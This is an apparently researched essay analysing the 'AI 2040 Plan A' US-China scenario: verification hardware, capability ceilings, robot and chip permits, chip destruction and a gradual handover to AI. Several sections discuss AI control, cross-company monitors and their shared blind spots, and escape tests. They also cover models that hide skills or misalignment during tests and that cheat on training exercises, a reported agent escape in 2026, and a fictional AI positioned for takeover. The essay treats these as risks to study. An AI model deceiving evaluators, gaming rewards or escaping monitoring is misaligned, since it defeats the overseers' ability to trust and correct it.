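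One branch of the scenario follows a covert Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam. Plan A assumes that such a project has chips equal to about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for AI research. The project would therefore have about a two-hundredth of the computing power used for AI research worldwide. If research with a tenth of the computing power is three times slower, as Kokotajlo guesses, the project would work about twelve times more slowly. The scenario's default is superintelligence in 2030, a year after the deal, so the project would need about twelve years. This rough calculation agrees with Plan A's estimate, but it leaves out the published research that the project could copy.

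Hardware failures would also slow a covert project. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a twelve-year project would have to replace its chips twice while auditors watched the factories. The same reader guessed that spies would have a more than 70 per cent chance of discovering a covert project, but that estimate was for a world that had dismantled its chip factories and may not apply to Plan A.

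The reader also thought that Plan A was more vulnerable to a covert project than a world with few chips would be. Plan A would provide enormous numbers of legal data centres and robots, and a secret AI smarter than any other could help its owner seize them. Kokotajlo sees that abundance as an advantage, because a small hidden stock of chips matters less when the legal stock is large. He is probably right while the hidden AI is weaker than the legal ones, but his argument fails if the hidden AI overtakes them.

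*Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about these estimates and says that members of the team had different intuitions. *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work* recommends research on lie detectors and on AI auditors that protect privacy, either of which might help to expose a covert project. Alexander thinks inspections could no longer work once university equipment is enough to train a dangerous AI, and suggests that the deal should have achieved its purpose within a few decades.

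### What exists so far

Astral Codex Ten estimates that developing the monitoring equipment would take one to two years, while Harack and colleagues allowed five years for a similar task. The first version of Plan A adds devices to existing data centres, so it does not depend on checks built into the chips.

Engineers have started to build parts of the system. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps and repeated computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification methods on servers with H100 chips. A government-funded team tries to defeat those methods and publishes the results, including the failures.

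According to the *Fides* documentation, Amodo graded 17 areas of engineering that Plan A's approach needs and found only four active. Most of the others, including the security of the computers that repeat the work, had not started or were not on track. *Fides* is only software and uses simulated data, so it can't show that the physical equipment would survive an attack.

Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum system, in which companies declare their work and inspectors check it with added devices and a sealed group of computers. The complete low-trust system is still only a proposal. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic questions about the taps, such as whether the light signal would remain strong enough after a splitter divided it and whether factories could make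 enough of the devices. If the equipment were not ready by 2029, inspectors could still count chips and confirm that some were switched off, but the two governments would have much weaker evidence about the chips that kept running.

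## Plan A: resuming under limits on capability, chips and robots

Once each government can see what the other's chips are doing, the two can let companies train new models again. In Plan A, companies resume in the early 2030s, and by about 2035 their models match the best human experts at almost every task. The governments control how fast the models improve. They also limit how many chips and robots each country may build, because machines that make more machines could leave one country far stronger than the other within a few years.

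### A ceiling that rises in steps

Semafor's *View* describes the first pause as lasting a couple of years rather than six months, perhaps because the main push to train stronger models starts only in the early 2030s. Existing companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, train the models in monitored data centres. Nobody may train a new model above an agreed level of ability, called the capability ceiling. According to Astral Codex Ten, both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and rate, and people worldwide can use the resulting models. Around 2035 the governments stop raising it, and a second pause begins. Larsen told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

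The steps are meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research, produce better AI researchers and so improve ever faster. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists a ban on such an explosion as the first of the plan's four principles. The 2035 ceiling is close to the point where an explosion could begin. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the authors' estimate that, without a deal, AI would go from outperforming top experts to superintelligence in only two months.

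The two countries raise the ceiling jointly, with no world regulator to set it. National regulators and independent risk assessors examine the published research, and a serious disagreement can reach the two presidents, as the one about continual learning does in 2031. A passage quoted in *Is it Actually a Deal?* predicts that this bargaining will end in a worldwide ban on any training practice that most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe. Either country can keep the ceiling where it is by refusing to raise it. That favours caution, but a government could also refuse in order to block a model that would mainly help its rival.

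Regulators judge a model by its safety case, which is an argument, backed by tests, that the model won't cause a disaster where its owners intend to use it. For models up to the level of top human experts, Plan A's safety cases rely mainly on control. Control means keeping an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to. The AI stays in a guarded data centre with a slow connection to the outside. AIs from other companies and countries monitor its actions, and people investigate anything suspicious. Companies also keep their models' written reasoning readable.

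To test these defences, people and AIs repeatedly try to break out. Researchers also train some models to be misaligned, under tightly controlled conditions, and measure how well they can hack computers or manipulate people. The developers then have to show that a model with those skills could not escape. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 suggests that developers are far from being able to make a convincing safety case. A model might also hide its skills during the tests. If the ceiling rises in small steps, each new model is only a little stronger than models that people have already studied, which reduces both risks but doesn't remove them.

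Under Plan A, the Consortium also tries to get most of the improvement in AI from larger training runs rather than from better algorithms, because governments can't take back an algorithm once it is known. It wants the AIs it releases to the public to be bad at AI research, so that a covert project can't use them for its own research. This will be difficult because an AI that is as good as the best programmers and mathematicians already has most of the skills of an AI researcher.

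Limiting research requires a way to measure it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Dean and Larsen, who helped write the plan, proposes that each company should log every job its chips do, with the type of chip, the hours used and the purpose. Because some chips are much faster than others, the company would convert the hours to a common unit. It would then publish the share that went into making models more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, while 51 per cent serves customers. The remaining 29 per cent would be left for other work, such as monitoring.

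Dean and Larsen concede that a company under pressure could cheat the basic version, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent. The classification is the weak point, because a company may describe training a model to find software flaws as safety research even though the same training may make the model a better programmer.

### Permits for chips and robots

Plan A limits production through cap-and-trade, a system taken from pollution control. A government sets a total, issues permits that add up to it and lets companies buy and sell them. The companies that can make the most money from a chip or a robot will pay the most for a permit, so officials don't have to decide who deserves one.

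*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that quotes the scenario at length, reports that the Consortium countries let their production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100 chips, about 25 times the world's computing power at the start of 2029. Companies want more than the cap allows, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

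Rodriguez and Cox describe the limit differently, as one doubling of the economy a year, whereas fourfold growth is two doublings. Both descriptions may be right, because the passage quoted from the scenario limits the machines, and an economy with four times as many robots doesn't produce four times as much if it is short of land, energy or raw materials. A limit on machines is also more practical, because inspectors can count machines as they leave the factory, while economists estimate growth afterwards and have to guess at the value of products that didn't exist a year earlier.

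Auditors in the chip factories would count the chips, but the caps would at first leave out those in ordinary computers and phones, which *Plan A* treats as a possible loophole. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a government might just manage to build an AI project out of 5 to 10 per cent of the world's computers, but not secretly. If a booming economy produced far more consumer hardware, the same amount of computing power would be easier to collect unnoticed. The authors suggest that once output seems likely to roughly double, governments should require permits for consumer chips, redesign the chips so they can't train AI, or do both.

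Robots need a limit partly because they could upset the balance of power. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which America's economy grows by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent. Each year America's economy multiplies by 2.5 and China's by 2, so the ratio of America's economy to China's rises by 25 per cent. After ten years the ratio is more than nine times what it was at the start, and America could crush China without breaking any rule about AI. China could do the same to America if it built robots faster.

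The cap on robots would also make it harder for a country to rebuild its chip factories if the deal collapsed, and it slows the loss of jobs. An automated factory that makes medicines could also make biological weapons, so the governments allow AI-run industry only in special economic zones, which foreign inspectors monitor much as they monitor data centres. RAND, an American research organisation, independently assessed the combination of human-level AI with agile, dexterous robots. It found that the benefits would probably outweigh the risks in many settings, but that the combination could create serious weaknesses in national security. RAND found no straightforward way to regulate the dangerous combinations without some economic cost.

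Counting robots is harder than counting chips. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that robots may not look like people, because a capable AI can do a great deal with simple mechanical parts, and factories won't always have workstations designed for human hands. If each machine needs one permit, a company has an incentive to build a single machine with twenty arms. Limiting AI-run industry to special zones would help, since inspectors could examine everything that entered a zone, whatever the owner called it. They would still need a rule for counting a crane, a delivery drone and a surgical robot in the same unit.

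The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious starting point. China already has more industrial robots than America, and Washington would object to a cap based on the number each country has when it signs. The reviewer says that allowing equal numbers per person would reduce China's advantage but not eliminate it. The American cap of 80 million robots is roughly one for every four people, and at the same ratio China could have about 330 million.

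The cap could also divide Americans, with Democrats wanting it low to protect jobs and Republicans wanting it high to create wealth. The reviewer would leave robots out of the first agreement and negotiate the cap a year or two later. But 2032 may be too late to protect workers, since the reviewer's median date for a large employment shock, if governments don't intervene, is 2031.

### Growth, jobs and the citizen's dividend

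Even with these limits, Plan A predicts that the world economy will grow about 200-fold in the 2030s. The footnote that gives this figure mistakenly says "roughly 200x orders of magnitude", which would be a factor of one followed by at least 200 zeros, as a reader pointed out under the AI Futures Project's announcement. The footnote's next sentence clarifies the meaning, since it says that the average person's real wealth also rises about 200-fold while the population hardly grows.

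A 200-fold rise is about 7.6 doublings, because 2 to the power of 7.6 is roughly 200. If the economy doubled every year, it would double ten times and grow 1,024-fold. The prediction therefore leaves the world well short of the limit that Rodriguez and Cox describe:

| Growth each year | Size of the economy after ten years | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 14 times as large | 3.8 |
| 60 per cent | 110 times | 6.8 |
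| 70 per cent | 200 times | 7.6 |
| 80 per cent | 357 times | 8.5 |
| 100 per cent | 1,024 times | 10 |

Summaries give slightly different rates of economic growth for the United States. The reviewer, working from the scenario's graph, reports a little over 80 per cent a year from 2033 to 2039, and Rodriguez and Cox give about 85 per cent by 2032–33. A Japanese account, ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, gives about 100 per cent in 2035. The lower rates fit the footnote better. Seven years at 80 per cent would make the economy 61 times as large, and growth of a little under 50 per cent a year from 2030 to 2032 would bring the total to 200 times.

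No large country has ever grown nearly this fast. China managed about 10 per cent a year for three decades, which economists considered extraordinary. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* predicts growth of 30 to 60 per cent a year, partly because the robot cap would hold growth back. It is mostly favourable to the scenario but criticises it for not explaining its robot forecasts in enough detail. Those forecasts matter because, without robots, AI could design a factory in an afternoon but people would still need years to build it.

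Most people in the scenario lose their jobs. Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes the scenario's description of 2033, when 60 million AI agents work nonstop at 20 times human speed. Matching their output at human speed would take the working hours of about 5 billion full-time workers. According to ITmedia, AI does about 85 per cent of all work by 2035. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, down from about 62 per cent in the scenario's 2027.

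The American government makes up for the lost wages with a citizen's dividend, a yearly payment to everyone. It ties the payment to the production of computing power, because the prices of most other things collapse. The published summaries disagree about the amount:

| Source | Early payment | Payment in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| *Plan A by AI 2040* | $45,000 in 2032 | |
| Astral Codex Ten | $25,000 in 2033 | $1.6 million |
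| ITmedia | | About $1 million |
| Webull | | $1 million |

For 2035, $1 million is the more believable figure. A dividend of that size would pay about 340 million Americans $340 trillion in total, and a $1.6 million dividend would pay them $544 trillion. American output is now about $30 trillion a year and would reach about $580 trillion by the end of 2035 on the growth path that fits the footnote, so the larger dividend would take nearly all of it. Alexander worked on earlier drafts of the scenario and may have used a figure from one of them, or adjusted differently for falling prices.

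The earlier start date also looks more likely. In Alexander's figures, the dividend grows 64-fold in two years, but if computing power grows by at most fourfold a year, 64-fold growth takes at least three years. In 2032, permits could pay for most of the dividend. If the government sold 80 million robot permits that year at $200,000 each, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each American.

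People in other countries get a smaller dividend, which a commenter on *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI* says is only because the authors thought an equal one would be implausible. American voters who receive tens of thousands of dollars a year from the dividend have a reason to keep the deal going. Kokotajlo made a similar case for the whole plan, telling Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", but that people have to avoid the dangers of AI if they want to enjoy the growth.

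### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

This growth makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. If it collapsed in 2035, each government would have far more chips than in 2029 and AI much closer to superintelligence. The researcher Tom Davidson compares the extra chips to dry tinder. He argues that a shortage of computing power might prevent an intelligence explosion altogether, and that Plan A would remove this protection. The reviewer is less worried, because researchers would have had several more years to learn how to align AI, and that knowledge may matter more than the speed of the race. Neither can be sure, because nobody knows how hard alignment is or how much an intelligence explosion depends on chips.

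Plan A uses mutually assured compute destruction, named after the nuclear doctrine that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed. *A Short Summary* quotes a passage in which the American and Chinese governments agree to build their new data centres in third countries that the rival could easily invade. China builds in Canada and America in Mongolia, and the hosts receive money, jobs and a share of the AI economy. If the deal ends, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys its own chips so that America can't take them. America likewise destroys its own chips in Mongolia.

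Under this arrangement, the owner destroys the chips. Governments could instead give each other remote switches for the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's team considered this for its treaty but left it out of the draft. A switch would work faster than an invasion, but it would also let one government ruin the other's economy with almost no harm to itself, at least until the other side retaliated.

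According to *A Short Summary*, Larsen thinks governments should build so many data centres only if moving quickly has large benefits, inspectors can verify what the chips are doing, and the arrangement for destroying the chips works. The first condition mainly means that covert projects are a serious danger. If any of the three conditions fails, he would rather the world built fewer chips.

The arrangement strongly deters an open breach, because a government that attempted one would lose the equipment it needed. If America began training a model above the ceiling in 2032, it would need its best data centres, most of which would be in Mongolia, with Chinese auditors inside and the Chinese army nearby. If America lost every chip built after the start of 2029, it would have at most 4 per cent of the computing power allowed under its 2032 cap, even if it had owned all the world's chips in 2029.

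But destroying chips would not take the world back to 2029, because the algorithms would still be public and each country could keep copies of its best models. If the older data centres survived, countries would resume the race with 2029's chips and 2035's knowledge. If governments destroyed those data centres too, a covert project with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s could be the most powerful AI project in the world, and the government running it might welcome the agreement's collapse.

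The arrangement could also tempt a government that depends less on AI to strike first. The critique *Is it Actually a Deal?* raises this possibility in a reply to Kokotajlo. Suppose the American and Chinese economies are the same size, and AI data centres account for 80 per cent of American output and 50 per cent of Chinese output. If both countries lost their data centres, both would be much poorer, but China's economy would be two and a half times the size of America's. A government might strike first if it cared mainly about relative power, but not if it cared mainly about its people's living standards.

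American politicians who foresaw this would object to the deal, and the critic thinks China would have its own reasons to refuse, such as the risk that an unstable American president would end it on a whim. Limiting each economy's growth would not remove the problem, because two economies of equal size can still depend on AI to different degrees. Governments could reduce the temptation by keeping enough factories, farms and power stations running without AI, though this would be expensive.

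The critic also points out that nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear warning. Radar can detect missiles, and each side knows that the other has radar, but a dangerous advance in AI may show up only as a disagreement among experts about training records. *Plan A* makes the evidence public, which helps, but experts can still disagree about it. A government that wrongly believed the other was weeks away from superintelligence might send in its troops.

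An invader that arrived before the owner could destroy the chips would capture a working data centre and double its advantage. Each country would therefore want its self-destruct system to act within minutes. A system that fast would leave little time to check whether an attack was real, so it would be more likely to destroy the chips by mistake.

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* describes an argument that some of this danger is useful. If great powers will sabotage any rival that gets too close to superintelligence, none of them can race ahead alone, and AI can develop only on terms the others accept. On this view, governments should prepare for sabotage openly and make clear which actions would provoke it. Plan A goes further by deliberately making each side vulnerable. It also gives both sides inspectors and a negotiated ceiling, so they have much better information than two rivals watching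 each other through spies. That information is less useful if they haven't agreed how to settle disputes about what it means.

The deal may well not last long enough. The scenario gives it a 48 per cent risk of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. If that risk were spread evenly over the years, the deal would have about a two in three chance of lasting from 2029 until the ceiling stops rising in 2035, and about an even chance of lasting until 2040. The risk will probably change over time, though. The reviewer expects AI to become much better at detecting and punishing cheats, which would make the deal more stable in its later years, when a collapse would also do the most damage.

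## Plan A: a second pause and the handover to AI systems

Once AI systems match the best human experts, in about 2035, governments keep the capability ceiling fixed until the end of 2039. Companies can run more copies of the permitted models, but nobody may train anything smarter. Governments spend these years finding out how far they can trust existing AI systems before putting any in charge of infrastructure and weapons.

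### Why the ceiling stops at expert level

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that controlling AIs at about human level is a solvable problem, because a human expert can look at a task and say what the AI should have done. No expert could do that for a superintelligence. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that today's alignment methods more or less work, and may also more or less work on expert-level models, which are fairly similar to current ones. He expects stronger systems to be harder to align, partly because they could scheme more coherently and would have options that never came up in training.

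Stopping earlier would be safer, but weaker AIs would be less help with alignment research. Greenblatt and Larsen, who helped write the scenario, discuss this trade-off in an alignment roadmap, which a reader summarized in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*. They would normally pause once models are just capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research. They call the roadmap a very rough draft, and they wrote it for Plan C, in which one responsible company is at most a year ahead of its rivals. They say a developer with a large lead could also stop at earlier points and still have time for the main pause. Plan A gives every developer that extra time, which is why its ceiling can rise in steps before 2035.

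Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the main pause should last years instead of months. A misaligned AI might realise that it is misaligned and hide this until hiding no longer matters, so ordinary testing could miss the worst faults. Researchers may have to stop and restart training several times with a different design. Safe methods may also be less efficient. Kokotajlo compares written reasoning with neuralese, the unreadable internal reasoning that Plan A discourages. If neuralese were five times as efficient, a developer using written reasoning would need five times the computing power for the same result. Even if computing power grew fourfold a year, the fastest rate Plan A allows, making up the difference would take about fourteen months.

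### The alignment programme

The programme first improves the control methods used in the early 2030s. AIs from other companies still monitor each AI, and engineers strengthen the monitoring whenever a test attack gets past them. The tests build up evidence, but only about the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test. Alexander says that if an AI makes progress towards escaping anyway, people should be prepared to trade with it and not treat it purely as an enemy.

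The monitors need to differ from one another. Suppose each of three monitors misses one harmful action in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one in a thousand, but if they have the same blind spot, they will still miss one in ten. Plan A may make shared blind spots more likely, because nearly all algorithms would be public and dozens of companies could train their models in much the same way.

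Kokotajlo expects the monitoring to reveal that the AIs are misaligned, though not "perfectly evil". For example, they might sometimes be dishonest because of how companies trained them. Some of the programming exercises used in training are probably impossible to solve as intended, so a model can earn its reward only by cheating. Companies that are racing fix some of these exercises and move on. During a pause, they could check all of them, retrain the model and see whether it still cheats.

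Researchers would also work on interpretability, which means inferring a model's reasoning from its internal workings. They could change the training process so that models depend more on their written reasoning, or design new models that are easier to interpret. A company racing its competitors has little reason to do either if the result is slower.

The aim of this stage is to build an AI that understands honesty as people do and has an extremely strong aversion to lying. This is hard to test, because a dishonest AI that recognises a test can tell the truth until the test is over. Plan A's researchers could try their tests on the misaligned models they deliberately create. If a test can't detect a model they know to be dishonest, a pass from an ordinary model is weak evidence of honesty. Interpretability could provide a second check that doesn't depend on what the AI says.

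Kokotajlo thinks a couple of years of heavy investment could produce AIs that are "non-robustly virtuous", meaning that they would be honest and hard-working as far as anyone could tell, but might not remain so in unfamiliar situations. Governments would then set huge numbers of them to work on alignment. Kokotajlo imagines a billion AIs thinking at 100 times human speed, equivalent to 100 billion years of human research every year. He doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but finds it plausible that these AIs could do it in a few years.

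People could still check the results only at human speed. If all of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences became reviewers, each would have more than a million years' worth of research to check every year. AIs would therefore have to check most of each other's work, and an AI that was only pretending to help could do great damage. The roadmap argues against using even smarter AIs at this stage, partly because people would have to hold them back until they had understood the research.

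In Alexander's best case, this research replaces today's models with more mathematical systems that researchers can prove to be aligned, or at least corrigible, meaning that they accept correction. Even then, a proof would cover only the property that researchers had defined mathematically, and honesty is hard to define that way.

Technical research alone also cannot settle what an aligned AI should want. People would have to decide how far it should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or look for moral truths on its own. Alexander thinks each country might instil its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals, with the AIs bargaining over any conflicts. One of the scenario's authors admitted, in the discussion under the group's announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, that making AIs good enough at philosophy for such questions may be very difficult, and wished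 the team had thought about it more carefully. The author hopes many people will make progress during their years of access to roughly human-level AI.

### Who decides that the pause can end

According to ITmedia, researchers must be able to train honest and altruistic AIs reliably, and to verify that they have done so, by the end of 2039. Alexander writes that people should be very certain the expert-level AIs are fully aligned before handing over any part of government, and that before anyone builds superintelligence, they need an alignment method that will also work on it, which is harder to show.

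According to the roadmap, the AIs need to be in a "Basin of Good Deference", meaning that they are aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are better than themselves in all three respects. Otherwise faults could accumulate. If each new generation had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, there would be almost a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure in ten generations.

As with the earlier steps, America and China must both agree to raise the ceiling, and neither Alexander nor ITmedia describes a standard that, once met, would oblige a government to agree. After the handover, AIs do much of the judging. In ITmedia's account, each generation of AIs verifies the next, and Alexander would let aligned AIs say when superintelligence is safe. The most important human judgement therefore comes before the handover, when people decide whether to believe the expert-level AIs.

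If researchers never solve alignment, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely. Alexander explains that superintelligence follows soon after the handover in 2040 only to keep the story moving, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure.

Waiting that long would be dangerous if people still held all the power. If the risk of collapse continued at the rate the scenario estimates for the first ten years, a deal signed in 2029 would have about a one in four chance of lasting intact until 2050 and about a one in a hundred chance until 2100. A covert project that needed twelve years would finish in about 2041. Alexander proposes first giving aligned AIs the final say over the most dangerous decisions, to make a broken deal or a nuclear war much less likely during the wait. But this requires AIs that people can already trust, so it would not help if the research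 failed to meet even the first standard.

The roadmap mentions another option, copying human brains into software. The copies could work as fast as AIs, so people wouldn't need to rely on an AI's judgement where they couldn't check it. It suggests, with very low confidence, that powerful AIs and an enormous budget could achieve this in three to five years, which would just fit into the second pause. *Pause at least after unipolarity* (2026) argues for a much longer pause, possibly centuries, once a single power or a peaceful Plan A coalition has something like a worldwide monopoly on violence. Such a pause would be far more stable, but countries would have to give up their military independence, a much larger concession than admitting inspectors.

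### Trust and decisions

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the group that wrote Plan A, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they put AIs in a position to betray them successfully. They hand over decisions when the AIs choose what happens, even if a person formally approves it. The draft compares the second case to a child king with a grand vizier. The king's word is law, but someone trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier.

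In *AI 2027*, the AI system Agent-4 is running much of its company's network security and designing its own successor by September 2027, so it could already put itself on course to take over. Executives and politicians keep arguing and giving orders for months afterwards. In the slowdown ending, another AI system, Safer-4, negotiates a treaty, and the committee in charge approves it without objection. Whenever the committee objected in the past, Safer-4 patiently explained why it was wrong, and the committee came to agree. Human approval of a treaty may therefore be weak evidence that humans are in control.

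An AI can be trustworthy and still be a poor choice to make decisions. The draft's example is a nonprofit's board hiring a chief executive. A candidate might be completely honest and obey every order, yet have a different attitude to risk from the board's and lead the organisation in a direction the board never wanted.

One commenter found the idea of handing over trust vague. The commenter argued that a country's workers could seize their employers' property by acting together, but nobody would say the shareholders had handed trust to them. The commenter preferred to ask how much oversight people have and whether power lies with one AI or with many competing ones. An author liked the analogy and admitted to being somewhat dissatisfied with the group's terms. The commenter's questions also suit Plan A better, because its handover is gradual.

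### Which functions people hand over

In Plan A, people hand over research and ordinary work to AIs first, while still controlling them. They hand over infrastructure and the armed forces from 2040, if the alignment research has succeeded. The last column of the table is a judgement about these arrangements and is not part of the scenario.

| Function | When AIs take it over | What people keep | Could people take it back? |
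|---|---|---|---|
| AI and alignment research | During the 2030s | The capability ceiling and control of the data centres | Yes, while the controls work |
| Most economic work | About 85 per cent by 2035 | Laws, permits and caps | Yes, but at enormous cost |
| Infrastructure | From 2040 | Government policy | Perhaps, if other systems can run it |
| Final say over weapons | From about 2040 | Day-to-day government | Probably not without the AIs' consent |
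| Creation of superintelligence | After the military handover | A consultative role for governments | No |

Research is the easiest function for people to take back from the AIs, because the AIs work in guarded data centres and people can reject their results or switch the machines off. Doing so loses time, and people can't unlearn an algorithm that has already been published.

In 2037, a government would still have the legal power to order companies to stop using AI, but most production would stop too. Many people would not have done their old jobs for years, and some jobs would never have had human workers. Voters who lived on the citizen's dividend would also have good reason to oppose such an order.

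The last function Alexander would hand over to AI is what he calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. He would leave the "policy layer" to people, so the American president and China's leader would still run their countries day to day. An aligned AI would control the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them if someone attempted a coup and ordered a strike for no reason. Alexander favours this because the dangers of waiting, such as nuclear war and the collapse of the deal, come from people. But an AI that can refuse an unlawful order can also refuse a lawful one. Governments would have to agree in advance on what counts as a coup, and the AI would have to apply that definition in a crisis.

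AIs could also guarantee agreements between countries. *Types of Handoff to AIs* suggests that America and China might want to promise to respect each other's sovereignty forever, to escape an arms race in robots and other weapons. Neither can trust the other's future leaders to keep the promise, but both might trust suitably trained AIs. The superpower deals in *AI 2027* use the same idea. Such a guarantee is weak if a government can retrain or dismiss the AI when the promise becomes inconvenient, but preventing governments from doing this also prevents them from correcting a mistake in the AI's values.

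### The case for deliberate steps

A gradual handover lets people see how AIs perform in research and business before relying on them for defence, but people may drift into the last steps without choosing them. The roadmap predicts that AI companies will keep improving their models until people are too slow to follow what is happening, and argues that a planned handover at a definite point would be safer. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* similarly recommends handing over the management of AI risks, if at all, to systems only slightly above the minimum ability required.

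Plan A generally expects powerful people to trust AIs too early, while the AIs may still be misaligned, and to hand over decisions too late, when human approval mostly slows things down. It describes this prediction as uncertain, because it can be sensible to keep decisions from a trustworthy AI that has different values.

A commenter on the draft said that for a full handover of decisions to go well, the AIs must be wise even on questions where nobody can easily check the answer, must really be trying to answer those questions as people intend, and must not be seeking power for themselves. The commenter suspected that the first two conditions might be harder to meet than the third. The commenter also thought it could still be right to hand over trust when there is a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, because the alternatives may be worse. That argument is reasonable in the middle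 of an arms race, but it is much weaker under Plan A, where the alternative is usually another year of the pause.

### Losing influence one sensible step at a time

Even aligned and obedient AIs might leave people with little power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. Companies automate to keep up with competitors, and ministries automate to improve services. Each change can encourage others, for example when companies that have grown rich from AI use their money to influence the law.

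Plan A creates much of the situation they fear, because most people lose their jobs and the government can raise its money by selling permits for chips and robots. Kokotajlo warns in the interview that governments will have less incentive to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". The second pause does little to reduce this danger, because it stops models from getting smarter but not from replacing people. Citizens therefore lose bargaining power during the years when they are supposed to decide whether to hand over their remaining power to AI systems.

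The plan's main reply is to spread AI widely. Kokotajlo says that when many companies in many countries sell similar products under public scrutiny, AI becomes a commodity with something like a food label, and no single company can use it to manipulate elections. This is a good defence against a monopoly but a poor one against gradual disempowerment, because competition helps push companies to replace people.

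Another reply is that AI will give people better advice. Alexander describes AI forecasters that help voters and politicians judge what a policy will do, and trustworthy AI advisers might well warn people that they were losing control. But the advisers might also take control through their advice. A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* pointed out that a president who makes every decision personally, but always relies on an AI's briefings, has come close to handing over the decisions without appearing to. Voters could compare advisers from rival companies and countries, which would help as long as the advisers didn't all share the same bias.

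The handover also depends on officials who are willing to act on bad news. Inspectors and interpretability researchers might find clear signs that an AI was deceiving people, and a regulator could still dismiss the signs as measurement error. The temptation to do so would be strongest in 2039, after years of waiting, with enormous benefits expected from superintelligence and both governments afraid that the deal might not last. An appendix on how Plan A could go wrong describes this kind of failure, with regulators who defer to companies and decision-makers who underestimate the risks because they are biased towards their own success.

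Publishing the research is a partial remedy, because outside scientists could dispute a regulator's excuse. The threat of losing its data centres also deters a government from cheating alone. Neither safeguard works as well if both governments want to believe the same reassuring interpretation. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Unstable Pause", for example, both governments loosen their limits openly, so inspectors have no breach to report.

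## Short interim deals to slow development

Plan A depends on monitoring equipment that engineers have barely begun to build, and in its scenario governments have until 2029 to prepare. A president who became alarmed sooner would have to settle for a smaller agreement and whatever checks already existed. Several proposals from the autumn of 2026 address that situation. Some would stop the most dangerous work for a few months while governments negotiate a better agreement, and others would let it continue until an agreed warning sign appears.

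### A president with a few weeks to act

A scenario published in September 2026 opens with an emergency meeting at the White House. The president fears that superintelligence could permanently escape human control, and he asks the heads of the AI companies and his security advisers what to do. The author calls the next two to four weeks "the scramble" and expects them to resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis more than a treaty negotiation. Diplomats took three years to negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and governments took two more to implement it. In the 1962 crisis, President Kennedy and about fifteen advisers had thirteen days and knew little about Soviet intentions.

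The scramble should produce a rough deal, which gives the two governments about three months to negotiate a lasting one:

| Phase | Length | Limits | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scramble | Two to four weeks | None yet | Existing intelligence |
| Interim deal | About three months | Training that could lead to recursive self-improvement, in the largest data centres | Spies, satellites, export records and inspectors |
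| Durable deal | Open-ended | Uncontrollable AI, in all countries | New equipment, under something like a treaty |
| Safe superintelligence | Only if people want it and know how to build it safely | Not specified | Not specified |

After governments signed the interim deal, companies could keep improving their models until they came close to recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind the intelligence explosion that Plan A tries to prevent. According to Plan A, only a few data centres are large enough for the necessary training, so inspectors could concentrate on those.

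Under one proposal, American companies would sign a "Pacing Charter" setting out what they wouldn't do and how they would check on one another. Signing would be voluntary, though the government could reward companies that signed and put pressure on those that didn't. The president would rely mainly on executive powers at first and bring in Congress and other countries later. He could start before China agreed, but America wouldn't go far alone under this proposal.

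Many of these hurried choices would be hard to reverse. If the charter let companies keep buying chips, they would end the pause with more computing power and could then advance quickly. If safety research continued, someone would have to decide how much it would be allowed to improve a model's abilities. Whatever Washington conceded to Beijing in the first month would become the starting point for the next negotiation. The scenario does not yet settle who would approve a restart, or how to keep that decision away from people who would profit from resuming early or from never resuming.

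During the three months, the government would spend heavily on verification, as it did on COVID-19 vaccines under Operation Warp Speed. A thousandth of the roughly $4.6 trillion in federal pandemic relief would be $4.6 billion. By the author's count, fewer than 100 people now work seriously on verifying frontier AI, and the number could grow a hundredfold or more. The author therefore wants today's researchers to concentrate on tools a president could use at once, such as satellite monitoring of the heat from data centres, records of chip sales and procedures for inspectors, and to leave more elaborate equipment until the money arrives.

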